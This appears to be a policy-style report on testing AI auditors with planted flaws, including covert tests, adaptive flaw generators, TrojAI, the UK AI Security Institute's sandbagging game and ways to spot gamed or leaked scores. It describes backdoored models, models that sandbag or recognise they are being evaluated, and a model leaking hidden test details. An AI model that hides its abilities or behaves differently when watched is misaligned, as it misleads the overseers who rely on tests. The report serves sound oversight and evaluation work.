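A covert AI audit needs a believable client. A regulator can't invent a leading AI company, because everyone in the field knows them all. It could ask a real developer to commission the audit, just as several Houston police officers let the quality team submit requests in their names. A less famous client could also work, such as a hospital group that has adapted a freely available model and wants it checked. Someone at the client must be able to answer questions, because the audit firm may call. The Houston team tells officers after it has used their names, in case an analyst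 calls about a case they have never heard of.

The model also needs a plausible history. An auditor may ask for earlier versions, training records, user complaints and the names of the engineers who made particular decisions, and the dates have to agree. Traces of the planting can reveal the test, as neat handwriting can. The invented names that recurred in Anthropic's fake documents would make an attentive auditor suspicious, and so would signs that someone had recently trained the model on one narrow subject. The regulator shouldn't send the same model to two firms at once, because their staff may compare notes, as the two drug analysts in Houston did.

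An audit firm can consent to tests long before they happen. Its contract could state that up to 5% of its jobs over the next two years may be tests, that it will receive its normal fee for them, and who will see the results. The staff should be told this too. They will then think any job has up to a 5% chance of being a test, but the firm would probably have heard about the programme anyway, and people who have agreed to occasional tests have less reason to feel tricked.

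Very few people should know which job is the test. When European banks hire hackers to attack them, only a small control team knows about it. For an AI audit, the people who know might include the designer, the referee, one official at the regulator and one or two people at the client. None of them should work for the audit firm or benefit from its score. The airport cases suggest that the regulator should also avoid telling its own press office, regional staff and senior managers unless they have a task in the test.

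Unannounced tests can cause false alarms, because an auditor who finds evidence that a model is helping users make weapons may rightly call the client's board, the regulator or the police. The official in charge of the test must be reachable at any hour, and the contract should name an emergency contact for auditors to call before anyone outside the client. That contact can check a sealed list and end the test at once. The client must keep the flawed model away from real users during the test and delete it or lock it away afterwards. If the auditor also finds a real flaw that nobody planted, the regulator must tell whoever uses the original model about it.

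### Whether the result is worth the deception

All this work produces few data points. A firm that finds the flaw in 7 of 12 covert tests has a detection rate of 58%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 28% to 85%, so the firm could be either poor or very good. With 58 finds in 100 tests, the interval would narrow to about 48% to 68%. But if tests make up 5% of a firm's work, 12 tests require 240 jobs, which would take 12 years for a firm that does 20 large audits a year.

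Planting several flaws in each model would produce more data, but a model with six unrelated faults looks suspicious, and an auditor who does unusually well on that model may find all of them. Pooling results from different firms is more promising. If 12 firms each took five covert tests and found 35 of the 60 flaws between them, their average detection rate would probably lie between about 45% and 71%. A regulator could learn from this that clean reports from the group deserve less trust than it had given them, though not which firm is best.

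In Houston, the supplies for covert toxicology tests cost $28,901 in 2018, compared with $1,765 for the open tests the laboratory bought. Most of the laboratory's other sections spent little or nothing on supplies because the police gave them old evidence. Staff are the larger expense, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that such a programme needs at least two full-time staff. An AI audit takes far longer than a blood test. If one audit cost $100,000 (an invented figure), 12 would cost $1.2 million, not including the cost of building models and cover stories.

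Deceiving auditors about which jobs are tests can delay their response to real flaws. In the example of the tidy training records, 54% of the jobs that look like tests are genuine. An auditor who finds something alarming in one of those genuine jobs might assume it is a drill and wait for somebody to say so. The contract should therefore require auditors to report every flaw as real, and let them say that they suspected a test only after they have filed the report. Genuine clients may also suffer, though less seriously, if auditors start to doubt that they exist.

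A commissioner would usually do better to announce a test's date but keep its content secret. An announced test costs less, deceives nobody, and measures what a firm can do when it tries. Covert tests are worth their cost when the commissioner already trusts a firm's ability but doubts that it puts as much effort into ordinary clients' work as into announced tests. A few covert tests across a group of firms may be enough to show whether that doubt is justified.

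Automated validators are much easier to test repeatedly, since a regulator can run the same auditing agent hundreds of times, but they may recognise tests too. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model much weaker than today's best, could pick out the test from a pair of transcripts, one of a test and one of ordinary use, about 83% of the time. Before a test begins, a regulator could show a separate copy of the agent a mixture of planted and genuine jobs and ask which are planted. If the copy does much better than chance, the designers need to find and remove the clue.

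## Generating planted flaws that adapt to the validator

A firm that takes enough tests will learn what they tend to contain, even if the commissioner never publishes them. An adaptive designer responds by checking which planted flaws the firm missed and planting more of that kind next time. The firm then works harder on finding those flaws, the designer looks for what it now misses, and the cycle repeats.

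### The designer and the validator as opponents

In the earlier example with two flaw families, a firm with 4 units of effort neglected family B to suit a fixed test and found only 70.2% of real flaws.

A designer who sees that result will plant nothing but B in the next test, and the firm's score will drop from 0.919 to 0.594. If the firm then puts all its effort into B, the designer can switch back to A and the firm will find nothing. The firm does better to prepare for the average of all the tests so far, which makes the swings shrink:

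| Test | Share of planted flaws from A | Effort on A | Effort on B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 3.10 | 0.90 | 0.919 |
| 2 | 0% | 3.10 | 0.90 | 0.594 |
| 3 | 100% | 1.90 | 2.10 | 0.850 |
| 4 | 0% | 2.27 | 1.73 | 0.822 |
| 5 | 100% | 1.95 | 2.05 | 0.858 |

The firm's effort settles at 2 units on each family, where it finds 0.865 of the flaws in each. With any other split, one family would get less than 2 units, and the designer would plant flaws only from that family. So 0.865 is the highest score the firm can guarantee on any test. The designer can also prevent the firm from scoring higher than 0.865, however it splits its effort, by planting equal numbers of flaws from each family.

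A firm that finds 0.865 of the flaws in each family also finds 0.865 of real flaws, whatever the real mix is. That is 16 percentage points more than under the fixed test, and only one point less than the firm could achieve if it knew that 30% of real flaws belonged to A. The main attraction of adaptive tests is that the commissioner doesn't have to estimate how common each family is.

### Flaws that nobody can plant, and flaws that never occur

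Suppose there is a third family, C, that no designer knows how to plant, such as faults that appear only when thousands of copies of a model work together. Looking for C can't raise the firm's score, so the firm puts no effort into it, and its detection rate on C is zero.

The score stays at 0.865 however common C is. If C makes up 20% of real flaws, the firm finds 69% of all real flaws, and if C makes up half, it finds 43%. A firm that ignored the tests and divided its effort equally among all three families would find 74% of each, and would find more real flaws overall than its rival once C made up more than about 15% of them. But it would score only 0.736 and probably lose the contract.

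Adapting for longer doesn't solve this, because the designer can choose only among flaws it knows how to build. The guarantee holds only for mixes of A and B.

The reverse problem arises when designers can plant a family of flaws that never occurs in practice. Suppose one such family, D, is so hard to find that effort spent on it is only a quarter as productive as effort spent on A or B. If the firm neglects D, the designer plants it. To keep its three detection rates equal, the firm has to spend 2.67 units on D, which leaves 0.67 each for A and B. It then finds 49% of real flaws, far fewer than under the lopsided test that the adaptive designer was supposed to improve on.

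The commissioner can prevent this by limiting each family's share of the test. If D could make up at most 5% of any test, the firm would score best by ignoring D and would again find 86.5% of real flaws. The commissioner therefore still needs some idea of which flaws are realistic, but a rough one is enough.

### Producing a supply of new flaws

Adaptive tests use up flaws quickly, so software has to generate most of them. Researchers already use a similar method to train AI systems that repair programs. In *SWE-growth* (2026), one AI system plants bugs and another tries to fix them. New bugs come from the tasks that the repairer failed in the previous round, and only bugs that pass automatic checks go into the next round.

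A test of AI auditors could follow a similar loop, starting with a large batch of candidate models, each with a different flaw or a different way of planting it. No batch can cover every combination. For one round of a US government contest in finding hidden flaws, analysts had about 300 models but counted about 900 million possible combinations of the settings they were studying.

Next, someone has to confirm that each flaw is present and that the model is safe to handle. A generator that searches for flaws that auditors miss might produce a model that helps people make weapons. The commissioner can restrict the generator to harmless stand-ins, such as the preference for Italian food that Szablewski and colleagues planted, and keep every candidate model on isolated computers.

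The designer then runs current auditing tools on the candidates and records how many tools find each flaw, as a measure of its difficulty. The test should include flaws from every level of difficulty. If the designer kept only the flaws that every tool missed, a firm that used the same tools would score close to zero just because of that selection.

The designer should hold back part of each batch for later and retire flaws once firms have seen them. Researchers tend to reuse material instead, because it saves work and makes results comparable. For example, *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) trained new models on four of the document collections behind *AuditBench*, using the same two-stage procedure. An auditor who had practised on *AuditBench* would have an advantage with these models too.

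Retired flaws that no current tool has found still need to be kept secret, because a list of them would be very useful to someone who wanted to hide a flaw.

### What trojan-detection contests have shown

The longest test of such a process is TrojAI, a contest in detecting trojans, also called backdoors. It was run by IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how testers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, while research teams wrote software to tell the two kinds apart. People designed the models rather than an automated generator, but they changed the models from round to round and intended each round to be harder than the last.

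The testers published part of each round's models for practice, scored the software on another part and kept the rest in reserve. They ran the software on their own machines, cut off from the internet, so no team could examine the test models by hand. In one round they studied closely, some teams did better on the practice models than on the test models. But the teams did about as well on the reserve models as on the test models, so they apparently hadn't worked out the test answers through repeated submissions.

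Even the simpler models took 5 to 10 hours each to make on a powerful processor. For every two models in the contest, the testers had about three left over that were either not accurate enough or not needed.

#### A generator's habits

TrojAI's models also carried traces of how they were made, much like those Minder and colleagues found. In one round, the designers gave language models fixed phrases as triggers. Given the first word of its phrase, a model would write the rest, which made the trojan very easy to detect, so the designers had to find another method. Trojans were also easier to find when all the models were adapted from one public model, because a detector could compare each of them with the original. The designers trained models from scratch whenever they had the resources.

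*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a detector that examines only a model's weights, so it needs neither the trigger nor the model's outputs. The method is simple and worked on several kinds of model, which makes it attractive as a quick check. But the detector could be detecting signs of how one group of designers trains models, and might miss a trojan that someone else made differently.

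Automated generators can also produce repetitive flaws. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) had a single AI model both plant bugs and repair them. When simply told to plant a bug, the model made superficial one-line changes. Other methods, including turning the model's failed repairs into new tasks, produced more varied bugs. In a test of auditors, the designer and the auditing agent might also overlook the same things if they ran on the same language model.

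#### Learning the last round

TrojAI's detectors often specialised in the round they were built for. When the testers ran detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two, several of the best did poorly. A team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers gradually produced detectors that also worked on earlier rounds, which Reese and colleagues count as a success for the programme.

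It is weaker evidence about new flaws, because the team had been able to study the earlier rounds. None of its third-round detectors did well on the fourth. A commissioner that wants to know whether adaptive tests build general skill should therefore check results on the next batch before the validator has had time to adjust.

#### Flaws that are too clear

Even checking that a planted flaw is present can distort a test. In a TrojAI round with language models, the designers used only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time, and the best detectors from four teams got perfect scores. The testers then tried the same detectors on 12 models whose trojans worked less reliably. Some detectors did much worse, and the weakest scored close to chance.

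Twelve models are too few to estimate the size of the effect, and in an earlier round on question answering, detectors did almost as well on unreliable trojans as on reliable ones. But nobody ensures that a naturally occurring flaw appears 95% of the time. Designers could keep planted flaws that appear less often and confirm them by testing the model more times.

#### Designers and detectors in one contest

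*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022) came closer to the two-player game. According to the rules on its CodaLab page, designers in one track submitted sets of trojaned networks, and the winners were those whose networks were hardest for several detectors to distinguish from clean ones. Teams in another track built detectors, and in the final round they faced new networks made with the winning designer's method.

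The contestants greatly improved on strong existing detection methods. But each side moved only once. The designers worked against existing detectors, the detector teams responded to the best designer, and the contest ended before any designer could respond in turn. Few people took part. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026), an account of a later contest by the European Space Agency, reports that no more than 18 teams entered the detection task.

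The 2023 contest used a language model with 1,000 planted triggers, each of which made it produce a particular text. Contestants knew the texts and had to find the triggers. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that it was fairly easy to find some input that produced the right text, but hard to recover the planted trigger. Three standard methods scored between 0.105 and 0.131 out of 1 for recovering the planted triggers.

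An auditor in that position has found a real weakness that a client would want to hear about, but a referee who compares the report with the designer's notes would give the finding no credit. The commissioner has to decide before the test whether such a finding counts.

### Clean decoys and false alarms

A designer who opposes the validator can also try to provoke false alarms by including clean models that look suspicious. False alarms matter more in ordinary work than in a test, because most real models are presumably free of serious flaws. Suppose a firm flags 80% of flawed models and 20% of clean ones. In a test where 40% of the models are flawed, 73% of its warnings are correct. If only one real model in a hundred is flawed, 4% of its warnings are correct, and clients will soon stop listening. To work this out, a commissioner needs to know how often the firm flags clean models as well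 as its detection rate.

Guaranteeing that a model is clean is also hard. TrojAI's testers found that models trained without any trojan could still learn something similar, a false shortcut from their training data, such as associating cows with grass. Detectors kept flagging such models. The contest had to count these as false alarms, but an attacker could exploit some of the shortcuts just like a planted trojan, so a client might want to know about them.

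### The UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a 2025 game that the UK AI Security Institute ran with the research group FAR.AI. It is the fullest test of AI auditors against designers who were free to oppose them. A model sandbags when it hides what it can do during testing, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model because its test results looked harmless.

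The red team supplied five models for each game. Two of them performed below their ability on at least one test, and three were benign. The blue team had to say which were which and give a probability for each. Both teams had three or four people.

The rules ensured that each label was true. A sandbagging model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test when given a secret password, which proved that it had an ability it wasn't using without it. The password couldn't contain help with the task. A benign model couldn't score more than 5 points below the model it came from, and a referee checked it for signs of bad intent.

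Within those limits, the red team could choose models and tests that made the blue team's job harder. It gave some of the benign models odd but harmless habits, such as switching languages mid-task. One of the sandbagging models had an odd habit too, so the blue team couldn't assume that a strange model was benign. The red team could not train its models against tools that read a model's internal activity.

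The blue team couldn't compare the five models with each other, because a real auditor would usually have only one. To win outright, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for both sandbaggers and at 50% or less for every benign model. The referee also had to give its evidence against the sandbaggers at least 4 out of 7 for clarity.

The teams first played a trial game, in which the red team made only a token effort and used three unmodified models as the benign ones. This let the organisers practise handing over the models and check for gaps in the information barrier between the teams. The final game had two phases with the same five models. In the second, the blue team could also retrain the models on a few examples to see whether their performance jumped. The blue team didn't learn its first-phase results until both phases were over.

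| | Trial game | Final game, phase one | Final game, phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed (person-hours) | 40 | 160 | 80 |
| Sandbagging models identified | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Benign models wrongly suspected | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Models classified correctly | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The blue team identified one sandbagger every time, so a test without decoys would have given it the same score in all three columns. The columns differed in their false alarms. In phase one, the team put the probability of sandbagging above 90% for all three benign models, and the only model it was confident about releasing was a sandbagger.

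Retraining exposed that sandbagger in phase two and cleared one of the benign models. But the blue team also became less sure about the sandbagger it had caught in phase one, and no longer flagged it. It ended with two out of five correct, the same score it would have got by flagging every model and one less than by clearing every model.

The blue team was short of time and never retrained one of the benign models it suspected. It also never retrained any model on the test that would have exposed the sandbagger it missed. Taylor and colleagues' later analysis suggests that this retraining would probably have corrected both mistakes, but they warn that success after the game is weak evidence because the researchers already knew the answers.

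The red team's extra effort probably explains much of the drop from four correct to one. But only one person was on the blue team in both games, and the tests and models also differed.

Taylor and colleagues say that their results don't give a detection rate. They had only ten models across the two games and only one blue team. If each model in the final game counts as an independent trial, one correct answer out of five is compatible with a true success rate between about 1% and 72%. Both sandbaggers in the final game also came from the same original model.

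The planted sandbagging may also differ from real sandbagging. The red team trained the models directly to underperform, so the models never had to reason about doing it. A model that decided to hide its abilities might reveal this in its written reasoning, or it might resist the auditors more cleverly. The game is better evidence that auditors can fail badly against a capable opponent than of how often they would fail in practice.

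### Why a low score is hard to turn into a pass mark

Suppose a regulator requires an audit firm to find 80% of planted flaws to keep its licence. If the test is fixed, the regulator can try it on several firms to see whether 80% is reasonable. This is harder with an adaptive designer, because the difficulty then depends on how good the designer is and how long it has been working.

In the simple example, a firm with 4 units of effort can guarantee itself a score of 0.865 when the designer can plant two equally difficult families. If the designer learns to plant a third, the firm's best guarantee falls to 0.736, and it falls further to 0.632 with four families and 0.393 with eight. The firm has not become any worse, yet it would have passed in the first year and failed in every later one, even if it had improved a little each time.

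A low score can also mean that the flaw was impossible to find. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* raises the possibility that someone could hide a trojan so well that finding it would require breaking strong encryption. If so, contestants may have made progress only because the organisers made the problem easier than it could have been. A designer who made flaws as hard to find as possible could push every firm's score to zero, and the regulator would not learn which firm was best.

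Automated designers make the problem more pressing. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Audits With Prompt-Level Strategic Deception*, Daniels, Moodley and colleagues (2026) tested one against several auditing methods. Audit success fell in every setting, but the auditors' confidence mostly did not. A score against such a designer is closer to a worst case than to a forecast. The researchers note that their designer got repeated feedback from the methods it was trying to defeat, whereas a real misaligned model would probably have to succeed the first time. They also tested each method separately, while a real auditor could combine several and look for contradictions.

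TrojAI set a pass mark in its early rounds. It measured error with cross-entropy, which penalises confident wrong answers heavily. Answering "50%" for every model gives an error of about 0.69, and the target was half that. Some teams met it, but they spent a lot of time adjusting their stated probabilities, and learned to avoid very high or low ones so that a mistake would add less to their error. The programme later switched to measuring how well a detector ranks trojaned models above clean ones, which such adjustments don't affect.

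A regulator could make adaptive scores easier to interpret by running a standard auditing agent on the same flaws. A firm's score of 45% could be excellent or poor on its own, but if the agent finds 20%, the firm has shown that it adds something. The regulator could also limit the designer's time and computing power, and require evidence that someone has found each flaw without being told the answer. This requirement would exclude flaws that are impossible to find, but also flaws that no current auditor can find, which may be the ones the regulator most needs to know about.

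Screening flaws against only one firm's tools biases comparisons between firms. Suppose two firms each find 80% of the candidate flaws, and a flaw that one firm misses is no more likely to be missed by the other. If the designer keeps only the flaws that the first firm's tools miss, the first firm will score zero and the second will still score 80%. The designer should therefore screen the flaws against tools from all the firms or from none of them.

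It may be better to use two tests. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which asked contestants to identify four secret trojans, describes trojan benchmarks as a "basic sanity check" for the tools that find them. A regulator could first test firms on ordinary planted flaws of that kind, which any competent firm should find, and set a pass mark and a limit on false alarms. Firms that passed could then take an adaptive test with no pass mark. The regulator could use those results to decide which kinds of flaw a clean report from each firm can't yet rule out.

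## How to tell whether a good score has been gamed

Suppose an audit firm finds 18 of the 20 flaws in a regulator's test. The regulator can't tell from the score alone whether the firm is very good, has specialised in the kinds of flaws that regulator's designers plant, or got the answers from a leak.

### Comparing the score with a prediction

The easiest check is to predict each firm's score and look closely at any firm that scores far higher than predicted. At Oak Ridge, the site manager became suspicious because the guards won two mock attacks that they had lost in simulations.

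A regulator could predict a firm's score from its earlier work, or from how a standard auditing agent does on the same flaws. If the firm's true detection rate is 60%, it has only about a 0.4% chance of finding 18 or more flaws out of 20. But a regulator that tests 30 such firms has about a 10% chance of seeing at least one score that high. The prediction may also be out of date if the firm has since hired better people or bought better tools. And if the firm has cheated in every test so far, a prediction based on its past scores will be too high to expose it.

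The individual answers can reveal more than the total. In *Catching Cheating Teachers*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) searched for Chicago teachers who had changed their pupils' answers or told them what to write. They predicted how each pupil would answer each question, using past scores and background. Then they looked for classes in which many pupils gave the same unlikely block of answers, or got hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

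An audit firm that finds the flaws everyone else misses but overlooks the easy ones deserves similar scrutiny, as do two firms that make the same strange mistake. Both patterns can be innocent. The first firm may use an unusual method that suits hard flaws, and the other two may use the same language model.

### Repeating the test with fresh flaws

If the regulator suspects a leak, it can test the firm again with new flaws from the same designers. Chicago's schools did the equivalent in 2002. They let Jacob and Levitt help choose 117 classrooms, which took a different version of the exam three or four weeks later under much tighter security. A typical pupil gains about 15 points a year on this exam, and the reading results changed as follows:

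| Classrooms | Average change on the retest |
|---|---|
| Large gains and suspicious answers | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without large gains | −8.8 |
| Anonymous accusation of cheating | −6.8 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | −2.3 |
| Large gains but ordinary answers | Small increase |

The last two groups rule out the main innocent explanations. Pupils might have tried less hard because they knew the retest didn't count, but then the randomly chosen classrooms should have lost more than they did. Unusually good results also tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, but the classrooms with large gains and ordinary answers kept their reading gains. A regulator should therefore retest some firms it doesn't suspect. KPMG's regulator used the same basic idea when it inspected ten audits that the firm hadn't known it would pick.

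A retest of this kind can't detect specialisation. Chicago used another version of the same exam, so pupils whose teacher had covered only the material that usually appears on that exam would have kept their gains. An audit firm that has spent a year studying one design team's habits would also do well on that team's new flaws. The retest also misses a leak if the firm's source gives it the new answers too.

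### Measuring the familiarity gap

To detect specialisation, the regulator needs a designer whose work the firm doesn't know. Suppose the firm that found 18 of 20 familiar flaws then finds 11 of 20 flaws from a new designer. Its detection rate falls from 90% to 55%, a familiarity gap of 35 percentage points.

A gap this large is unlikely to be due to luck. The firm missed 11 of the 40 flaws. If familiarity made no difference, those misses would fall at random among the 40, and the chance that two or fewer would be familiar flaws is about 1.5%. Counting equally large gaps in the other direction doubles this to an exact two-sided p of about 0.03. The size of the gap is much less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7 to 57 points.

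Smaller gaps need much bigger tests. Suppose a firm's true detection rate falls from 85% on familiar flaws to 65% on new ones, and the regulator wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. The standard approximation for the number of flaws needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.85 × 0.15 + 0.65 × 0.35] / (0.85 − 0.65)² ≈ 70

The exact test is more conservative and would need about 80 flaws in each group. With only 20, the regulator would detect the fall less than a third of the time.

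Published games with human auditors have used far fewer flaws. Anthropic's game had one flawed model, and the UK AI Security Institute's had four across its two rounds. *AuditBench* has 56 models, but they share 14 behaviours, and a firm that finds one version of a behaviour is probably more likely to find the others. If the correlation between versions were 0.5 (an invented figure), four versions would provide as much information as 1.6 unrelated flaws. Each group would then need about 175 models. Running an automated auditor many times on the same model measures its performance on that model more precisely but doesn't add new flaws.

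### Why the gap needs a control group

Even a large, reliable gap doesn't prove specialisation, because the new designer's flaws may simply be harder. The regulator can find out by giving both sets to a control group of validators who know neither designer. Here are two results it might get:

| | Familiar designer's flaws found | New designer's flaws found | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm being checked | 90% | 55% | 35 points |
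| Control group, first possibility | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Control group, second possibility | 65% | 60% | 5 points |

In the first possibility, the new flaws are harder for everyone, and familiarity could explain only 5 points of the firm's gap. In the second, it could explain 30 points.

Subtracting one gap from the other works only if harder flaws lower every validator's score by the same number of points, which often isn't true, especially near 0% or 100%. *ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) describes a better method, built to detect inflated benchmark scores in language models. The method tests 20 reference models on both the original benchmark and a similar new one, then fits a curve that predicts a model's original score from its new one. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the new benchmark, which predicts 37% on the original. It actually scores 72%,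 so the estimated inflation is 35 points.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested the method on models they had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. It detected 98% of the models whose gains should not have carried over to new questions of the same kind, while the best earlier method detected 71%.

Enough controls would be hard to find in auditing. There may not be 20 audit firms that know neither designer, and automated agents may struggle with flaws that people find easy. Some controls may also have studied the familiar designer's published work. That would usually make the test more conservative, so the regulator would be more likely to miss a specialised firm than to accuse an honest one.

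Without a clean control group, the regulator could look at which firms have the largest gaps. Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, added unfamiliar questions to New York's maths tests. Questions about Pythagoras' theorem, for example, usually use one of a few whole-number triangles, which pupils can memorise without learning the theorem. An unfamiliar question might have an answer that isn't a whole number and need a calculator.

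Koretz and colleagues couldn't interpret the overall gap between scores on familiar and unfamiliar questions, so they checked whether it was related to signs of coaching. One such sign was a pupil having scored just below the pass mark the year before, which gives a school a strong reason to coach that pupil. They found a relationship in many of their trials but none in others. A regulator could similarly check whether firms that narrowly failed last year now have larger gaps than the rest.

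### Estimating missed flaws without planting any

A regulator can also estimate how many real flaws a firm misses by giving the same real system to two firms that work separately. This method, called capture-recapture, comes from ecology, where biologists catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many marked animals turn up in a second catch. Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, date the method's introduction to software inspection to 1992.

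Suppose two firms each find 18 real flaws, and 8 of these are the same. The second firm found 8 of the first firm's 18, or 44%. If it also found 44% of all the flaws in the system, then its own 18 are 44% of the total. The total is therefore 18 × 18 / 8, or about 40. The firms found 28 different flaws between them, so about 12 are still missing. In general, the estimate is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each firm found and m is the number both found. The same figures put each firm's detection rate on real flaws at 44%. If one of them scored 90% on planted flaws, the regulator would have good reason to doubt that the score reflects its ordinary work.

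The formula assumes that the second firm is as likely to find a flaw the first firm missed as one it found. Shared training breaks this assumption. Suppose the system has 40 flaws, and both firms learned from the same published cases. Each finds 80% of the 20 flaws that resemble those cases and 10% of the other 20, so each still finds 18. But now both firms find about 13 of the same flaws, and the formula gives a total of 18 × 18 / 13, or about 25. The firms have found 23 between them, so only two flaws seem to be missing when the true number is 17. Each firm's detection rate appears to be 72%, but it is 45%.

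Other errors push the estimate up. If each firm in the first example also reported four problems that weren't real, the formula would give 22 × 22 / 8, or about 60 flaws. A referee therefore has to confirm every finding and decide when two reports describe the same flaw before anyone applies the formula. The estimate also rises when firms have different strengths, because their findings overlap less. In *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), AI models from three companies missed different planted defects but together found them all. The formula would estimate that some had not been found.

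Software inspections suggest that capture-recapture estimates are usually too low. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, tested several versions of the method on eight sets of requirements documents with known defects. None was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, versions that allowed for some defects being harder to find had a median error of 5% to 16%. Hiring four or five audit firms to examine one system would be expensive.

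Two very different methods can sometimes give a good estimate of the total number of faulty items. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, ran a rule-based program and an AI auditor on 140 faulty data items. The program flagged 92 and the auditor 65. Together they flagged 112 different items, so both flagged 45. The formula gives 92 × 65 / 45, or about 133, close to the actual 140.

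Repeated audits by one AI model are far from independent. When Dong's auditor looked for defective programs, one reading caught 10.7% of them and eight readings caught 30.0%. Eight independent readings, each with the same chance of catching each program, would have caught about 60%.

Agents from two firms may have similar blind spots even if they run on different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, on one dataset, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Errors were more alike between models from the same company and between more accurate models, so auditing agents' blind spots could overlap more as the agents improve.

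The regulator can't rely on the estimate to reveal this problem. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) used capture-recapture to estimate how many of AI agents' actions were missing from their activity logs. When the data included a separate record of what the agents had changed, the 95% interval contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. When the data came only from two logs that lost entries in the same outages, it did so in 10. A regulator should therefore ask firms about their tools, models and training material before it relies on the overlap in their findings.

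Capture-recapture uses the overlap between two firms' findings to estimate how many real flaws each firm missed. Nobody plants these flaws, so no designer can leak the answers. The two firms could still share their findings, which would increase the overlap and make both appear to have found a larger share of the flaws. If a firm does well on planted flaws but poorly on real ones, it may have specialised in planted flaws or received leaked answers, or the real flaws may be harder to find. Capture-recapture can't show which explanation is right.

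### Telling leaked answers from specialisation

A regulator can learn more by giving one firm both fresh flaws from the familiar designer and flaws from a new one. After allowing for difficulty with a control group, it would expect these patterns:

| | Original test | Fresh flaws, same designer | Flaws from a new designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally skilled firm | High | High | High |
| Specialised firm | High | High | Low |
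| Firm relying on leaked answers | High | Low | Low |

These patterns are less reliable for automated auditors, because they can learn general habits from leaked answers. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained language models on reworded benchmark questions. The models' accuracy on other questions from the same benchmark rose by up to 22 points, but most of the gains did not carry over to similar benchmarks. An auditing agent trained on leaked flaws could therefore look like one that had specialised legitimately.

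A report is stronger evidence of a leak if it contains something the firm couldn't have learned from the system or public sources. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes how the language model Kimi-K3.1-Pro, when asked to list its instructions for a music task, gave four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked but the instructions didn't mention. An audit report might similarly use the designers' private name for a flaw, or describe a flaw they planned but never built.

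To detect leaks, designers could put a different false detail in each person's copy of the plans. If one of those details appeared in an audit report, the regulator would know whose copy had leaked. A careful firm would avoid detection by checking every leaked answer against the model before reporting it.

Speed is weaker evidence of gaming. A firm that goes straight to the right document may have had help, but one auditor in Anthropic's game found the answer in 90 minutes without cheating.

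The regulator also can't tell from test results whether a firm hired a former designer or only read that designer's published papers, if the firm would learn the same habits either way. To find out, it would have to check whom the firm hired, what those people worked on before and which files they opened.
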